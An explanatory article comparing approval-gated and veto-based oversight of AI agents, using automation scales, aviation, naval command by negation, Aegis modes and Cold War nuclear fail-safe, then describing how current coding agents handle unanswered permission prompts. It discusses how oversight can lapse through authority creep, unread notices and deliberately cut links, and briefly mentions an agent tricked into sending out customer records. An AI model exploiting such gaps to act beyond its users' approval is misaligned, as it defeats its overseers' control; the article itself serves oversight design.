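# Asking permission or acting unless stopped: two ways to oversee autonomous AI agents

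## What is the difference between asking permission and acting unless stopped?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or spending money, usually in a long series of steps towards a goal that a person has set. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how much control humans keep over those steps. The agent can be required to wait until a human approves, or allowed to go ahead unless a human objects. Engineers, airlines and armed forces developed versions of both arrangements before AI agents existed, for autopilots, undersea robots, weapons and human subordinates, and each field gave them its own names.

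A developer can make even a very capable agent consult someone before every step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a developer can change how much an agent does without its user while keeping its model, tools and environment the same.

### The same deletion under each regime

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to tidy up a software project. The agent searches the folders, finds 214 files that look like leftovers from old builds, and prepares to delete them. Both arrangements mainly concern the deletion, because the search changes nothing.

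An agent that needs permission writes the delete command, then stops and asks the developer. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the prompt shows the command, a short description of it and a choice of answers. In the mode that asks about most actions, a "find" command that only lists files runs without a prompt, but the same command with a delete option needs approval. If the developer approves, the agent deletes the files. A refusal ends the agent's turn unless the developer gives a reason, in which case the agent continues working. If the developer is at lunch, the files stay in place and the job remains unfinished.

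An agent that acts unless stopped instead posts a notice that it will delete the 214 files at three o'clock, with a list of the files and a cancel button. The developer can press the button before three to keep them. If the developer is at lunch and doesn't press it, the agent deletes the files.

Under *approval-gated oversight*, the agent may not act until a human says yes, whereas under *veto-based oversight* it acts unless a human says no. The two differ only when nobody answers, in which case the agent waits under the first and goes ahead under the second. A developer who reads everything and answers at once gets the same result either way, stopping the bad deletions and letting the good ones through.

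A developer may not reply because they are asleep, never received the notice, are halfway through the list of files, or agree and see no need to answer. The software receives no reply in any of these cases, so the regime treats them all alike. A gate blocks the action even if the developer agreed but forgot to click, while a veto lets it proceed even if the developer never saw the notice.

The practical test of which regime is in force is whether the action happens when no human responds. The wording used for the human's choice is a poor guide. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, describe users who approve or reject single operations as "retaining a veto" over risky ones. That is ordinary English, but if the operation waits for the answer, the oversight is approval-gated. If a box offers "approve" and "reject" but runs the command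 after sixty seconds without a click, the oversight is veto-based.

### The veto window

A veto is useful only during the *veto window*, the time in which a human can still stop an action or undo it before harm is done. In the example, if the agent permanently erases the files at three o'clock, the window runs from the moment the notice reaches the developer until then. If the agent instead moves them to a trash folder that empties after thirty days, the window may be far longer. But it may also close before the thirty days are up. If the nightly build runs without a file it needs and customers receive a broken release in the morning, the window has closed, even though the developer can still restore the file.

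So the length of the window depends partly on the notice and partly on the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an action can be undone, which depends on what the tool does and how difficult a rollback is in practice, from whether a human must approve it, which depends on the oversight design. Adding an approval prompt does not make an erased file recoverable, but designers can replace an action with one that is easier to undo, such as moving a file to a trash folder instead of erasing it.

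*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats approval and reversibility almost as substitutes. At its middle level of autonomy, an agent's actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way of limiting the damage. Its example of a reversible action is a coding agent saving changes to a version-control system, which keeps the earlier versions. Its counterexample is an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. The time available to veto a command may be shorter than the time a person needs to notice anything, and in that case the veto provides no oversight of that action.

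### Where the regimes sit on the 1978 scale

The best-known attempt to rank such arrangements came from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels, from a human doing everything to a machine doing everything. Sheridan later wrote in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan wrote that this was never its purpose.

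Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, print a version that speaks of a supervisor and a subordinate, so that it fits a junior colleague nearly as well as a computer. At the lowest levels the subordinate gives no help or only offers options. The middle of the scale is what matters here:

- At level 5 the subordinate carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves.
- At level 6 the supervisor has a limited time to veto, after which the subordinate acts automatically.
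- At level 7 the subordinate acts and then has to report what it did.

At the levels above that, the subordinate reports only when asked (level 8), reports only when it decides to (level 9), or ignores the supervisor altogether (level 10).

Approval-gated oversight is level 5 on the scale, and the plain form of veto-based oversight is level 6. If the human doesn't respond, the agent doesn't act at level 5 but does at level 6. Level 7 is harder to place. If the agent reports that it has moved the files to the trash, the developer can still veto the action by restoring them, but not if the agent has erased them.

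Dekker and Woods point out that the scale doesn't help the supervisor decide when to step in. Shneiderman (2020) objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. So a system's position on the scale doesn't show how much control the human has. A developer who gets a clear list of files and a day to object may well have more control than one who must approve or reject a line of code they can't read.

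### What different fields call them

Aviation has the closest equivalents, which Billings (1991) describes in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*. Under *management by consent*, the automation works on its own towards the goals it has been given but needs the pilot's consent before it starts a new phase of flight or certain critical procedures. Under *management by exception*, it does everything the flight requires unless the pilot objects. Billings adds that consent must be informed, a condition that applies to any approval gate, and that designers still had to learn how to keep it from becoming perfunctory.

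Dekker and Woods trace the phrase "management by exception" to business management, where Frederick Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should get only condensed reports, with an assistant marking whatever was unusually good or bad. In the deletion example, by contrast, the developer was notified of the specific action. The naval practice of *command by negation* is closer to the deletion example. A subordinate acts within set limits and keeps the commander informed, and the commander speaks only to object. In all three arrangements, work continues unless someone objects, but the person who may object sees much more in some than in others.

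Weapons policy uses the term "loop" to describe human control over a system. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, gives the example of a pilot *in the loop* who has an AI system find the target but decides whether to attack and approves every step. A human *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene or override it. A human *out of the loop* neither monitors the system nor intervenes.

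People use "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, notes that "human in the loop" generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement, which is weaker than requiring approval before each action. He cites White House nuclear policy, which forbids AI meant to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "On the loop" means that a human can intervene, but not that they will be notified or have any particular amount of time to do so. DiNapoli also quotes a description of a system that can run with the human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator", so for that system the terms describe a setting that someone can change.

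Feng and his co-authors name five roles for the user of an AI agent. The *approver* can list in advance which actions need approval, and the agent otherwise comes back only when it is stuck, for instance because it needs a password. None of the five is a straightforward veto role, although users in some of the more involved roles can pause the work or take it over.

| Where the terms come from | Approval-gated (silence means no) | Veto-based (silence means yes) |
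|---|---|---|
| Scale of automation | Level 5 | Level 6, and level 7 while the action can still be undone |
| Aviation | Management by consent | Management by exception |
| Weapons policy | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
| Roles for users of AI agents | User as approver | No exact counterpart |

### Reviewing afterwards and switching off

Two other kinds of oversight are easy to confuse with a veto. One is review after the fact. Anthropic's *permission modes* page in the Claude Code documentation describes a setting for developers who would rather look over the agent's changes later than approve each edit. The agent can then edit files in its working folder, and run the ordinary commands for moving and deleting them, without asking. Reviewing an edit soon afterward works as a veto if version control can reverse it. But if the agent has deleted a file that nobody had saved elsewhere,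 the developer can't recover it by reviewing the change, and can only find out what went wrong and perhaps prevent a repeat.

The other is the general off switch. In the most autonomous arrangement that Feng and colleagues describe, the user is an *observer* who can read activity logs but cannot change the agent's course. The user's only control is an emergency switch that shuts off everything the agent is doing. Someone who happened to spot the coming deletion could use it, but that would also stop all the agent's other work. A veto stops only one action, which the human has had some chance to see coming.

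### Standing permissions and mixed systems

Few people want to answer the same question repeatedly, so most gates let them answer it once. A *standing permission* is a single approval that covers a whole class of later actions. For example, Claude Code's prompt for running a project's tests includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic explains that choosing this option saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in that project's repository.

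Approving a category of actions in advance is still a gate, because a human said yes, though before knowing the particular case. If someone has approved running tests, for example, the agent can later run them without asking, and it doesn't have to give anyone notice or time to object. There is also a veto only if someone is watching and could still stop the agent.

The safety of a standing permission depends on how well the actions it covers can be described in advance. Running the tests is fairly easy to describe, but deletion is harder. Wang and colleagues use the instruction to delete all temporary files in a project folder as their example of a decision that a fixed rule can't capture, because its safety depends on how the project is laid out and how its owner works. Claude Code is strict about one form of this command, though not about every way of deleting a file. If the agent uses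 "find" to delete everything ending in .tmp, an ordinary permission rule won't cover it, and the developer has to approve it each time or write a custom check.

An agent often can't be classed as a whole as approval-gated or not, because the rule can differ from one action to the next. Claude Code's rules can allow one kind of command, ask about a second and refuse a third within the same session. Aircraft mixed the two approaches decades ago. Billings reports that the Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot took an enabling action, the first case of management by consent he knew of in aircraft automation. Otherwise, modern flight management systems would fly the whole route as programmed unless the pilots changed it. The designers of the MD-11, another airliner of the time, let the aircraft rearrange its own subsystems after some failures but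 did not fully automate tasks whose effect on the mission was irreversible.

### What the choice affects

The most visible difference is speed. A gate delays every covered action until a person replies, whereas a veto delays it by at most the notice period. The two also fail in different ways. With a gate, harm can occur when someone approves a bad action, and useful work is blocked when nobody answers. With a veto, harm can occur when someone misses the notice or reacts too late. Accountability differs too, because a gate leaves a record that a particular person approved the action. A veto may leave only a record that nobody objected, and it is far from obvious what someone who didn't object has agreed to.

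The last difference is *authority creep*, a gradual shift in who decides that nobody chose as a whole. A team can start by requiring approval for every action, then give the agent standing permission to run tests, then to make edits, then to use a whole family of commands. Each step may have been sensible, but a year later the team may find that the agent decides most things alone.

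## How do armed forces decide which decisions need permission?

Armed forces decide in advance what subordinates may do without asking, because a crew under missile attack has no time to discuss it. A warship's crew can need permission for some decisions and, at the same time, be free to act on others unless stopped. The choice depends largely on how quickly someone must act and whether the commander could plan the response beforehand.

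### Mission command

Under *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The idea came from the Prussian and German armies. *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2025) describes how US doctrine now uses it. The most important part of an order is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the operation's purpose, the desired result and the limits on what subordinates may do. Commanders are supposed to write it themselves. Subordinates typically need to know the intent of commanders two levels above them, so they can still make sensible decisions if the plan collapses or the radio fails.

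The commander and subordinate must also be competent, trust each other and share an understanding of the situation. Subordinates' initiative has to be "disciplined", meaning that it stays within the commander's intent. A commander who lacks that trust, or doubts that a subordinate sees the situation the same way, tends to write longer orders that prescribe the method as well as the goal.

Distance once made it hard for commanders at sea to ask permission. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, gives the example of Captain Arthur Phillip, who was instructed to found a British colony at Botany Bay. When he arrived in 1788, he judged Sydney Cove a better site and put the colony there. He had little or no communication with his superiors for several years. Submarine captains still work much this way, because seawater limits communication and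 they need to stay hidden.

Mission command resembles a very broad standing permission, defined by a purpose instead of a list of actions. It doesn't depend on a veto, since superiors can't stop a subordinate they can't reach.

### How radar and missiles led to command by negation

Command by negation developed between the Second World War and the 1950s, as captains got more information and less time to use it. Before radar, tactical situations usually developed slowly, so a captain could run the ship from the bridge and sleep in a cabin a few metres away. Radar and sonar then brought in more information than a crew could display on the bridge in time. The US Navy responded with the Combat Information Centre, a room where the crew combined this information into one picture, and allied navies adopted the idea. Aircraft and guided weapons also made fighting faster. No captain could stay available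 and well informed around the clock for long, so captains began to let *warfare officers* decide for them, usually about the use of weapons.

A warfare officer works in the same room as the captain or on the same communications circuit. The officer announces an intention, such as turning the ship away from a torpedo, and carries it out unless the captain changes or stops it. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* explains that the officer can take the captain's silence as approval. Not waiting for a reply may save only seconds, but an incoming missile can travel miles in that time.

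The same method works across a group of ships. *JP 3-32*, the 2018 US joint doctrine for maritime operations, describes an officer in tactical command who hands air defence, anti-submarine warfare and other functions to separate warfare commanders. Each commander must "take the required action without delay" and keep the officer in tactical command informed. But coordinators, who manage shared resources such as helicopters, carry out the tasks they receive and don't start actions on their own.

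Officers who are further apart can use an "unless otherwise directed" message, which the US Navy shortens to UNODIR. The sender reports a plan and carries it out unless a superior objects. A destroyer captain might signal that, unless otherwise directed, the ship will leave its station at two o'clock to investigate a sonar contact. This works like the coding agent's notice about the 214 files and has the same weakness, because silence doesn't prove that the superior read the message. An officer who states an intention aloud in an operations room gives the captain less time to object, but can see whether the captain is listening.

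If another warship challenges the ship by radio, a warfare officer may have authority to give an approved reply at once and tell the captain immediately afterwards. This is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, not level 6. So under command by negation, the commander can stop some actions but can only correct others afterwards.

### Where the delegation stops

The Australian article defines command by veto narrowly. A commander delegates authority to an officer to speed up decisions, and the officer acts within defined limits and in the commander's presence. In practice, the officer mostly takes defensive or procedural actions, usually from a set of responses the commander has planned in advance. The commander remains accountable for whatever the officer does.

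Captains also renew their guidance often. *CO's COMBAT INTENTIONS*, a set of notes for US Navy captains, has them issue intentions at least daily while under way, with a review at each change of watch. These intentions cover the tactical situation, possible threats, planned responses and guidance for the people on watch. An officer who carries out a planned response therefore relies on recent permission. By contrast, a "don't ask again" rule in Claude Code carries over from one session to the next.

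A captain can give an officer full, partial or conditional authority over an activity, such as launching a helicopter or sailing near contested waters. These limits also change with circumstances. The officer may have more freedom when the enemy is close and the weapons are ready, and the limits may also change when the captain leaves the operations room.

For attacks on land with Tomahawk cruise missiles, by contrast, a higher headquarters develops and approves the mission, and the ship that launches the missile is responsible only for its safe flight over water. The ship's commander holds the authority to launch and never delegates it to a warfare officer. The commander can veto the launch only if it endangers the ship or its immediate surroundings. *JP 3-32* divides authority in a similar way for a whole group of ships. Subordinate commanders handle threats to the force, while the officer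 in tactical command keeps close control of "power projection", which includes attacks on enemy forces ashore.

The Australian paper's explanation is that a defensive action has to come quickly or the ship may be lost, whereas an attack can usually wait for approval. Ballistic missile defence supports this. It matters strategically, as a Tomahawk strike may, and the headquarters ashore usually has excellent information about the threat. But communication delays are too long for the headquarters to control the shot accurately, so it passes on the warning and the ship engages the missile.

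Navies allow some irreversible actions, such as destroying a target with a defensive missile, to go ahead unless someone stops them, because waiting could mean losing the ship. Whether an action can be undone therefore doesn't determine whether it needs permission. When there is time to ask, navies can require even a well-trained officer to get permission first. The extreme case is nuclear release, which only the president can order in the United States.

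### Rules of engagement and weapons control statuses

Most people who carry weapons are not beside their commander, so armed forces also delegate through written rules. *Rules of engagement* are orders that set out when, against whom and with how much force a unit may fight. They include standing permissions, prohibitions and a list of actions that need approval from above. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* compares a warfare officer's delegated powers to rules of engagement for a single ship. The officer may always use force in self-defence, whatever the captain has delegated, and the captain learns of it afterwards.

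Air defence units need something they can change faster than a long document. A commander can loosen or tighten their authority to fire by announcing one of three *weapons control statuses*:

- *Weapons free*: crews may fire at any aircraft that they have not positively identified as friendly.
- *Weapons tight*: crews may fire only at aircraft that they have identified as hostile.
- *Weapons hold*: crews may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

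"Hold" is an approval gate with an exception for self-defence. "Free" and "tight" are both standing permissions, but a crew may shoot down an unidentified aircraft only under "free". The commander therefore decides in advance what the crew may do without an identification, much as the designer of an AI agent decides what the agent may do without a reply. Neither status requires the crew to fire, so a person still makes the final decision.

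### The settings of the Aegis combat system

Aegis, the system that many US and allied warships use to track and shoot down aircraft and missiles, can make the final decision to fire itself. In a 2024 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe its main settings. Under "Auto SM", named after the Standard Missile, the system picks out threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must engage them manually. Under "Auto-Special", it fires at any threat that meets set parameters unless someone stops it. Aegis therefore offers both approval-gated oversight, through Auto SM, and veto-based oversight, through Auto-Special.

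Someone has to choose those parameters before the threat appears. The Australian article, on the Royal Australian Navy's Aegis destroyers, treats this programming as a command decision in its own right. If the system fires without anyone intervening, it does so because a person earlier specified what kind of target to fire at.

Other settings affect what the crew knows when it approves or vetoes a shot. Aegis can automatically query an aircraft's identification equipment and label the aircraft as friendly, unknown or hostile. It can also remove contacts from the display if they match the criteria for false ones, such as radar clutter from bad weather. A crew could make every decision to fire itself and still depend on software to identify each target, or to display it at all.

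The US Navy tries to counter this through staffing and training. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, and they can do so manually even when the system is running autonomously. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. It advised getting as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that didn't respond, but if time was short, the crew had to assume it was an enemy.

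Armed forces can use systems with similar settings in different ways. The US Army's Patriot missile system has nearly the same options as the Navy's Aegis, but Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy preferred that people decide. Even with that preference, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988.

### The dispute over trust and control

US military leaders have often treated command by negation as the Navy's name for mission command. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior US officer, described such differences between the services as a matter of phrasing. But in *Mission Command and the United States Navy*, Schaub (2017), an Army major writing as a student at the Naval War College, argues that the two have only decentralised action in common. Mission command is meant to work even though the senior commander won't know enough.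 Command by negation uses a communications network to give the senior commander enough knowledge to overrule people closer to the fighting.

He concludes that the method is fragile, because an enemy can disrupt the network. He also concludes that it discourages initiative, because subordinates who need at least silent approval for everything may think their commander doesn't trust them.

His first point is hard to dispute, since a commander can't veto an action without hearing about it and having a way to answer. The second depends more on how commanders behave. Under *JP 3-32*, subordinates are to act without delay, not seek approval. But an officer who waits for the captain's reassurance before acting is in effect asking permission.

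Some evidence suggests that commanders do interfere. A 2016 article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that Navy doctrine allows for command by negation but that intrusive oversight keeps the service from using it fully. At a meeting on new tactics that year, an audience member described staffs that sent ships rudder and engine orders over chat. When someone asked who else had seen this level of control, many people raised their hands. A show of hands is weak evidence of how common the practice was, but Admiral Ernest King had made a similar complaint in 1941, when he objected to commanders who told subordinates "how" as well as "what" to do.

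Authority creep can run upwards too, because the link that makes a veto possible also lets a senior officer take over decisions that doctrine leaves to someone else. The remedy the Naval Institute article proposes is harder training in which captains receive an objective and have to plan and carry out the mission themselves. It argues that superiors will interfere less once they have seen a crew manage alone.

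### Commanding robotic forces

The US Navy is now working out how to fit machines into this system. In February 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, its most senior officer, issued new "Fighting Instructions" that rely heavily on uncrewed vessels and aircraft. DefenseScoop's *Navy exploring options to solve its 'unmanned dilemma'* (2026) reports that the instructions call on the Navy to address "doctrinal shortfalls" in how it organises and allocates these craft. The new strategy also includes an "Enhanced Mission Command Framework", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

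At the time, the Navy assigned uncrewed systems by where they operated, so undersea drones belonged to the submarine force and flying ones to the aviation force. Caudle thought this didn't suit missions that need several types at once. He suggested a warfighting commander for robotic and autonomous systems, who would direct mixed groups of them to achieve what the strike group's commander wanted. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the details weren't settled, and Caudle told DefenseScoop that the idea was only about two weeks old.

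In September the Navy opened a development centre for robotic warfare in Virginia. Harper (2026), in *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*, reports that the centre will write tactics, train sailors and test equipment, including when an enemy has degraded or blocked communications. In October the Navy sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group, which Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, describes as a historic first. The Navy did not disclose which vessel it was or what it carried. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the resulting question of what the drones should do if an enemy sinks the ship controlling them.

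Caudle proposes putting a human officer between the strike group's commander and the machines. That officer could train with the rest of the staff, learn the commander's intent and answer for the results, as other warfare commanders do. But the proposal doesn't specify which actions the machines may take without asking.

### Is military delegation a fair model for AI agents?

There are good reasons for the comparison. Captains began to delegate because radar gave them more information than one person could follow, and a developer running several agents has a similar problem. Navies have also already extended command by veto to a machine. Aegis is allowed to act in Auto-Special mode because people have described the threat precisely and someone is watching, not because anyone expects it to have an officer's judgement or sense of duty.

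An AI agent falls somewhere between Aegis and a warfare officer. It interprets open-ended instructions, as an officer does, and often chooses how to carry them out. But it lacks much of what leads navies to trust an officer's interpretation, so each condition behind command by negation needs to be examined separately.

Agents can do well on bounded tasks. A developer can withhold a tool, and software will then block any attempt to use it, whereas only orders and training stop an officer from exceeding their authority. Drawing the boundary is difficult. Aegis can compare an incoming missile's speed and course with set parameters, but no such measurement shows whether an old file is safe to delete, as in Wang and colleagues' example of temporary files.

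*Known intent* is partly within the developer's control. An instruction to tidy up a project gives a task without a purpose or limits. The developer could add that customers receive a new release every morning and that nothing in the nightly build may change. Even so, a warfare officer has usually learned a lot about the captain's wishes that isn't in any order, while an agent has only its general training and what it can find in its instructions and files.

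On *shared training*, developers can run an agent through thousands of rehearsed tasks, far more than any officer could complete, and this can give good evidence of competence in similar tasks. But Kikuchi notes that trust between commanders and subordinates grows through repeated close contact. A software update can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the user's past experience with the agent may then no longer be a good guide. A flaw in a widely used model can also affect every agent that runs on it, whereas one officer's poor judgement affects one ship.

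Agents clearly fail the test of being *a subordinate who can be held to account*. The person who deploys an agent could be accountable for its actions, as a captain is for a warfare officer's, but an officer's own responsibility also gives them a reason to be careful. *Commanders in Chief and Other Commanders*, a chapter of US Navy regulations, requires commanders' authority to match their responsibilities. An officer who misuses authority can lose a command or face a court martial. A developer can take away an agent's permissions, but the agent faces no comparable penalty, so the people who set its limits need to take more care.

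Naval practice also gives less support to a general move towards vetoes than the phrase "command by negation" might suggest. Navies accept the risk of relying on a veto mainly because a delay could sink the ship. An agent sending a payment or erasing a customer database is seldom under such time pressure. Like a Tomahawk strike, these actions usually leave time for preparation and approval. Running tests or editing a draft is closer to the procedural work that captains delegate freely.

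The last condition is *a working link* between subordinate and commander. Most agents have an excellent link by naval standards, since they run on connected computers and nobody is jamming them, but often there is no person at the other end. Command by veto assumes the captain is in the room or on the circuit, and the officer's authority may change when the captain leaves. When a developer goes to lunch while an agent is working, the agent's permissions normally stay the same.

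## What should happen when no human answers?

Someone has to choose in advance what an agent does when its developer is at lunch or asleep. Nuclear command is the clearest case, because wrongly acting and wrongly waiting could both be catastrophic. A bomber that attacks without an order could start a war. But if bombers can never attack without an order, an enemy can keep them all from attacking by blocking the order. During the Cold War the United States chose one default for its bomber crews and another for a few senior commanders.

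### The bombers that turned back

In the 1950s the US Air Force worried that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, so it wanted them in the air at the first warning. But the warning might be false. In 1958 the head of the Air Force explained a solution to the other service chiefs in a top-secret note, which the State Department has since published as *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Crews would take off and fly towards their targets as far as a set point. If they hadn't received the "go" word by then, they had to fly home.

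The Air Force called this *fail-safe* or *positive control*. Time magazine traced the term "fail-safe" to the engineering principle that designers should assume a device will fail and make sure the failure does little or no harm. Its example was the "dead man's throttle" on American railways, which stops the train if the driver dies at the controls.

Fail-safe applied different rules to two parts of the same mission. In an emergency the bombers took off automatically, because they could still come back. They needed an order to fly on to the target, because nobody can undo a nuclear strike. According to the 1958 note, the Air Force also didn't want to launch missiles on a doubtful warning, because nobody could turn them back after a false alarm.

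The alternative was a recall system, in which crews fly on unless headquarters calls them back. The two systems give the same result as long as every message arrives. But in tests, the Air Force had gotten the "go" word to only 95% of the aircraft. If a recall message reached the same share and 100 bombers took off on a false alarm, 95 would turn back and five would attack the Soviet Union. Under fail-safe, all 100 would come home. Fail-safe does worse only in a real war, when five of the 100 would miss the order to attack and turn back.

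The Air Force also planned to recall bombers. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, it expected to identify a false alarm and call the aircraft home long before they reached the turning point. A lost recall message couldn't cause an attack, because the crew would still turn back without a "go". The remaining danger was a false "go", so crews had to check the order with their base. Time's *SAC's Deadly Daily Dozen* adds that two crew members and the pilot all had to authenticate the coded signal.

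A crew that hears nothing also needs a way to tell whether headquarters is silent or the radio is broken. In late 1958 the Air Force kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously for three months, in a test called "Head Start". According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that gets secret documents declassified, headquarters sent these crews frequent messages marked "no answer required". Only a different message would have committed them to combat. A crew that received the routine messages knew its radio worked, but headquarters couldn't tell which crews had received them.

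Positive control lasted for decades. A crew member who was on alert from 1979 to 1983 recalled in Air & Space Magazine that his mission folder still marked the point where the bomber would turn back unless it received an order to continue.

### The always/never dilemma

The weakness of fail-safe is that an enemy can prevent an attack by preventing the order. A strike that killed the president or destroyed the communications centres could leave the whole force waiting. To prepare for the loss of its ground centres, the Air Force put a general on board a converted tanker aircraft, from which he could direct the bombers. But this backup doesn't help if the only person allowed to give the order is dead.

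Students of nuclear command call this the *always/never dilemma*. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Many precautions help meet one of these requirements but make the other harder to meet. An extra code makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but it also adds a way for a genuine order to fail. Allowing a general to act alone has the opposite effect.

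### What Eisenhower delegated

President Eisenhower dealt with the "always" side by giving some commanders authority in advance, a practice known as *predelegation*. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), in 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. The instructions went to the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran American bombers, and of the European and Atlantic commands. Burr (2001), an analyst at the Archive, notes that there were other recipients.

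The instructions came with several conditions:

- There had to be no time or no way to get a decision from the president or a successor. In most cases a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as the survival of the command allowed.
- The attack had to be a major one, such as missiles fired at the United States from a submarine or a large assault on US forces abroad. It didn't have to be nuclear.
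- If the enemy had attacked only US forces overseas, the commander could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against Soviet territory.
- The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or a successor.

Eisenhower also wanted a commander to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened before responding to it. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and he opposed letting them pass the authority down without his approval.

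A commander who lost contact with Washington therefore also needed evidence of an attack before using nuclear weapons. This makes predelegation a standing permission that takes effect when the link fails. The rule for air defence was much looser. The National Security Archive describes it as allowing "almost automatic" use against incoming bombers. Eisenhower thought using nuclear weapons on military targets far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter".

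### What later presidents did with it

In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place, so they applied during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told officials in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that only the president should decide to use nuclear weapons. Even so, in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions, and Johnson did.

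By 1968 the instructions had the code name "Furtherance". According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), they required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. This applied even if only one of the two countries had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

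Johnson's advisers proposed changing this on 14 October 1968. The National Security Archive obtained notes of the meeting, which record that the response could now be limited and would target one country instead of both. A conventional attack would get a conventional response. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day, keeping the advance authority but limiting what commanders would do with it.

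Much less is known about what followed. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution indicates that predelegation continued until at least the late 1980s. In 1998, sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### When each default is safer

The same reasoning applies to any action that someone might need to approve or stop. The table assumes that a human who can answer does so correctly and in time.

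| Link to the human | The action is | Approval-gated (silence means no) | Veto-based (silence means yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Needed | The human approves it and it happens | It happens |
| Working | Harmful | The human refuses and it doesn't happen | The human vetoes it and it doesn't happen |
| Lost | Needed | It doesn't happen, and the benefit is lost | It happens |
| Lost | Harmful | It doesn't happen | It happens, and does harm |

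When the link is lost, which regime is better depends on which mistake would be worse and how likely each one is. Let H be the loss from taking a harmful action, B the loss from not taking a needed one, and p the probability that the action is harmful. The average loss is p × H if the agent goes ahead without an answer and (1 − p) × B if it holds back. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is greater than B / (B + H).

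Suppose that for the coding agent that plans to delete 214 old files at night, waiting until morning costs $20 in storage and delay, and erasing files the company needs costs $10,000. The agent should then wait if there is more than about a 1 in 500 chance that the deletion is harmful, and few people could rule out that much risk without looking at the files.

Acting without an answer can also be the better choice when waiting risks a much larger loss. If an agent suspects that a thief is using a stolen password, locking the account might cost its owner $20 in inconvenience, while leaving it open might cost $10,000. The agent should lock the account unless it is almost certain that nothing is wrong. Navies accept command by negation for missile defence for a similar reason.

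The formula doesn't include how often the link fails. A less reliable link makes the choice of default more important, but it doesn't change which default is better unless the silence itself is evidence about whether to act. In the nuclear case it was, because an attack was one of the likelier reasons for Washington to go quiet. A developer who doesn't answer at three in the morning is most likely asleep, so their silence isn't evidence about whether the files are safe to delete.

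The calculation also changes if someone can cause the silence deliberately. An enemy who cuts the link can block an action that needs permission, or let through one that goes ahead unless vetoed. A veto is a poor safeguard against someone who has tricked an agent into sending out customer records, because that person would want the warning to go unread.

Refusing to act can also cause harm. A bomber crew couldn't stop in mid-air, so the procedure was to fly home. An agent that loses contact halfway through moving a database may need a similar instruction, such as to restore the old version.

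### What unattended agents do now

Developers increasingly run agents on a schedule, or from a script with no screen to show a question. When no one answers, current products either wait, refuse the action and continue the run, end the run, or take the action anyway. One product may do several of these, depending on how the user started the agent.

When a Claude Code scheduled task on a user's own computer needs permission, it stalls until someone opens the session and answers, according to Anthropic. The app skips a scheduled run if the previous one is still in progress, so one unanswered question might block later runs too. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes the same kind of pause in its coding agent, Cortex Code. Both companies suggest running a new task once while watching it and approving its requests. In Claude Code, the user can choose "always allow" for each request, which creates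 standing permissions. These resemble predelegation, except that predelegation requires the user to be out of reach.

When an agent runs without a screen, the software commonly refuses actions that need permission and lets the agent carry on. According to Anthropic's current documentation, if a script starts Claude Code without choosing a permission mode, the software denies any action that needs approval, unless the user has arranged another way to approve it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies on a *sandbox*, a set of technical limits on which files and networks the agent can reach. Scheduled runs use the user's default sandbox, and any attempt to go beyond it fails, according to OpenAI's *Automations*. If an automated reviewer doesn't answer in time, the action also doesn't run, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

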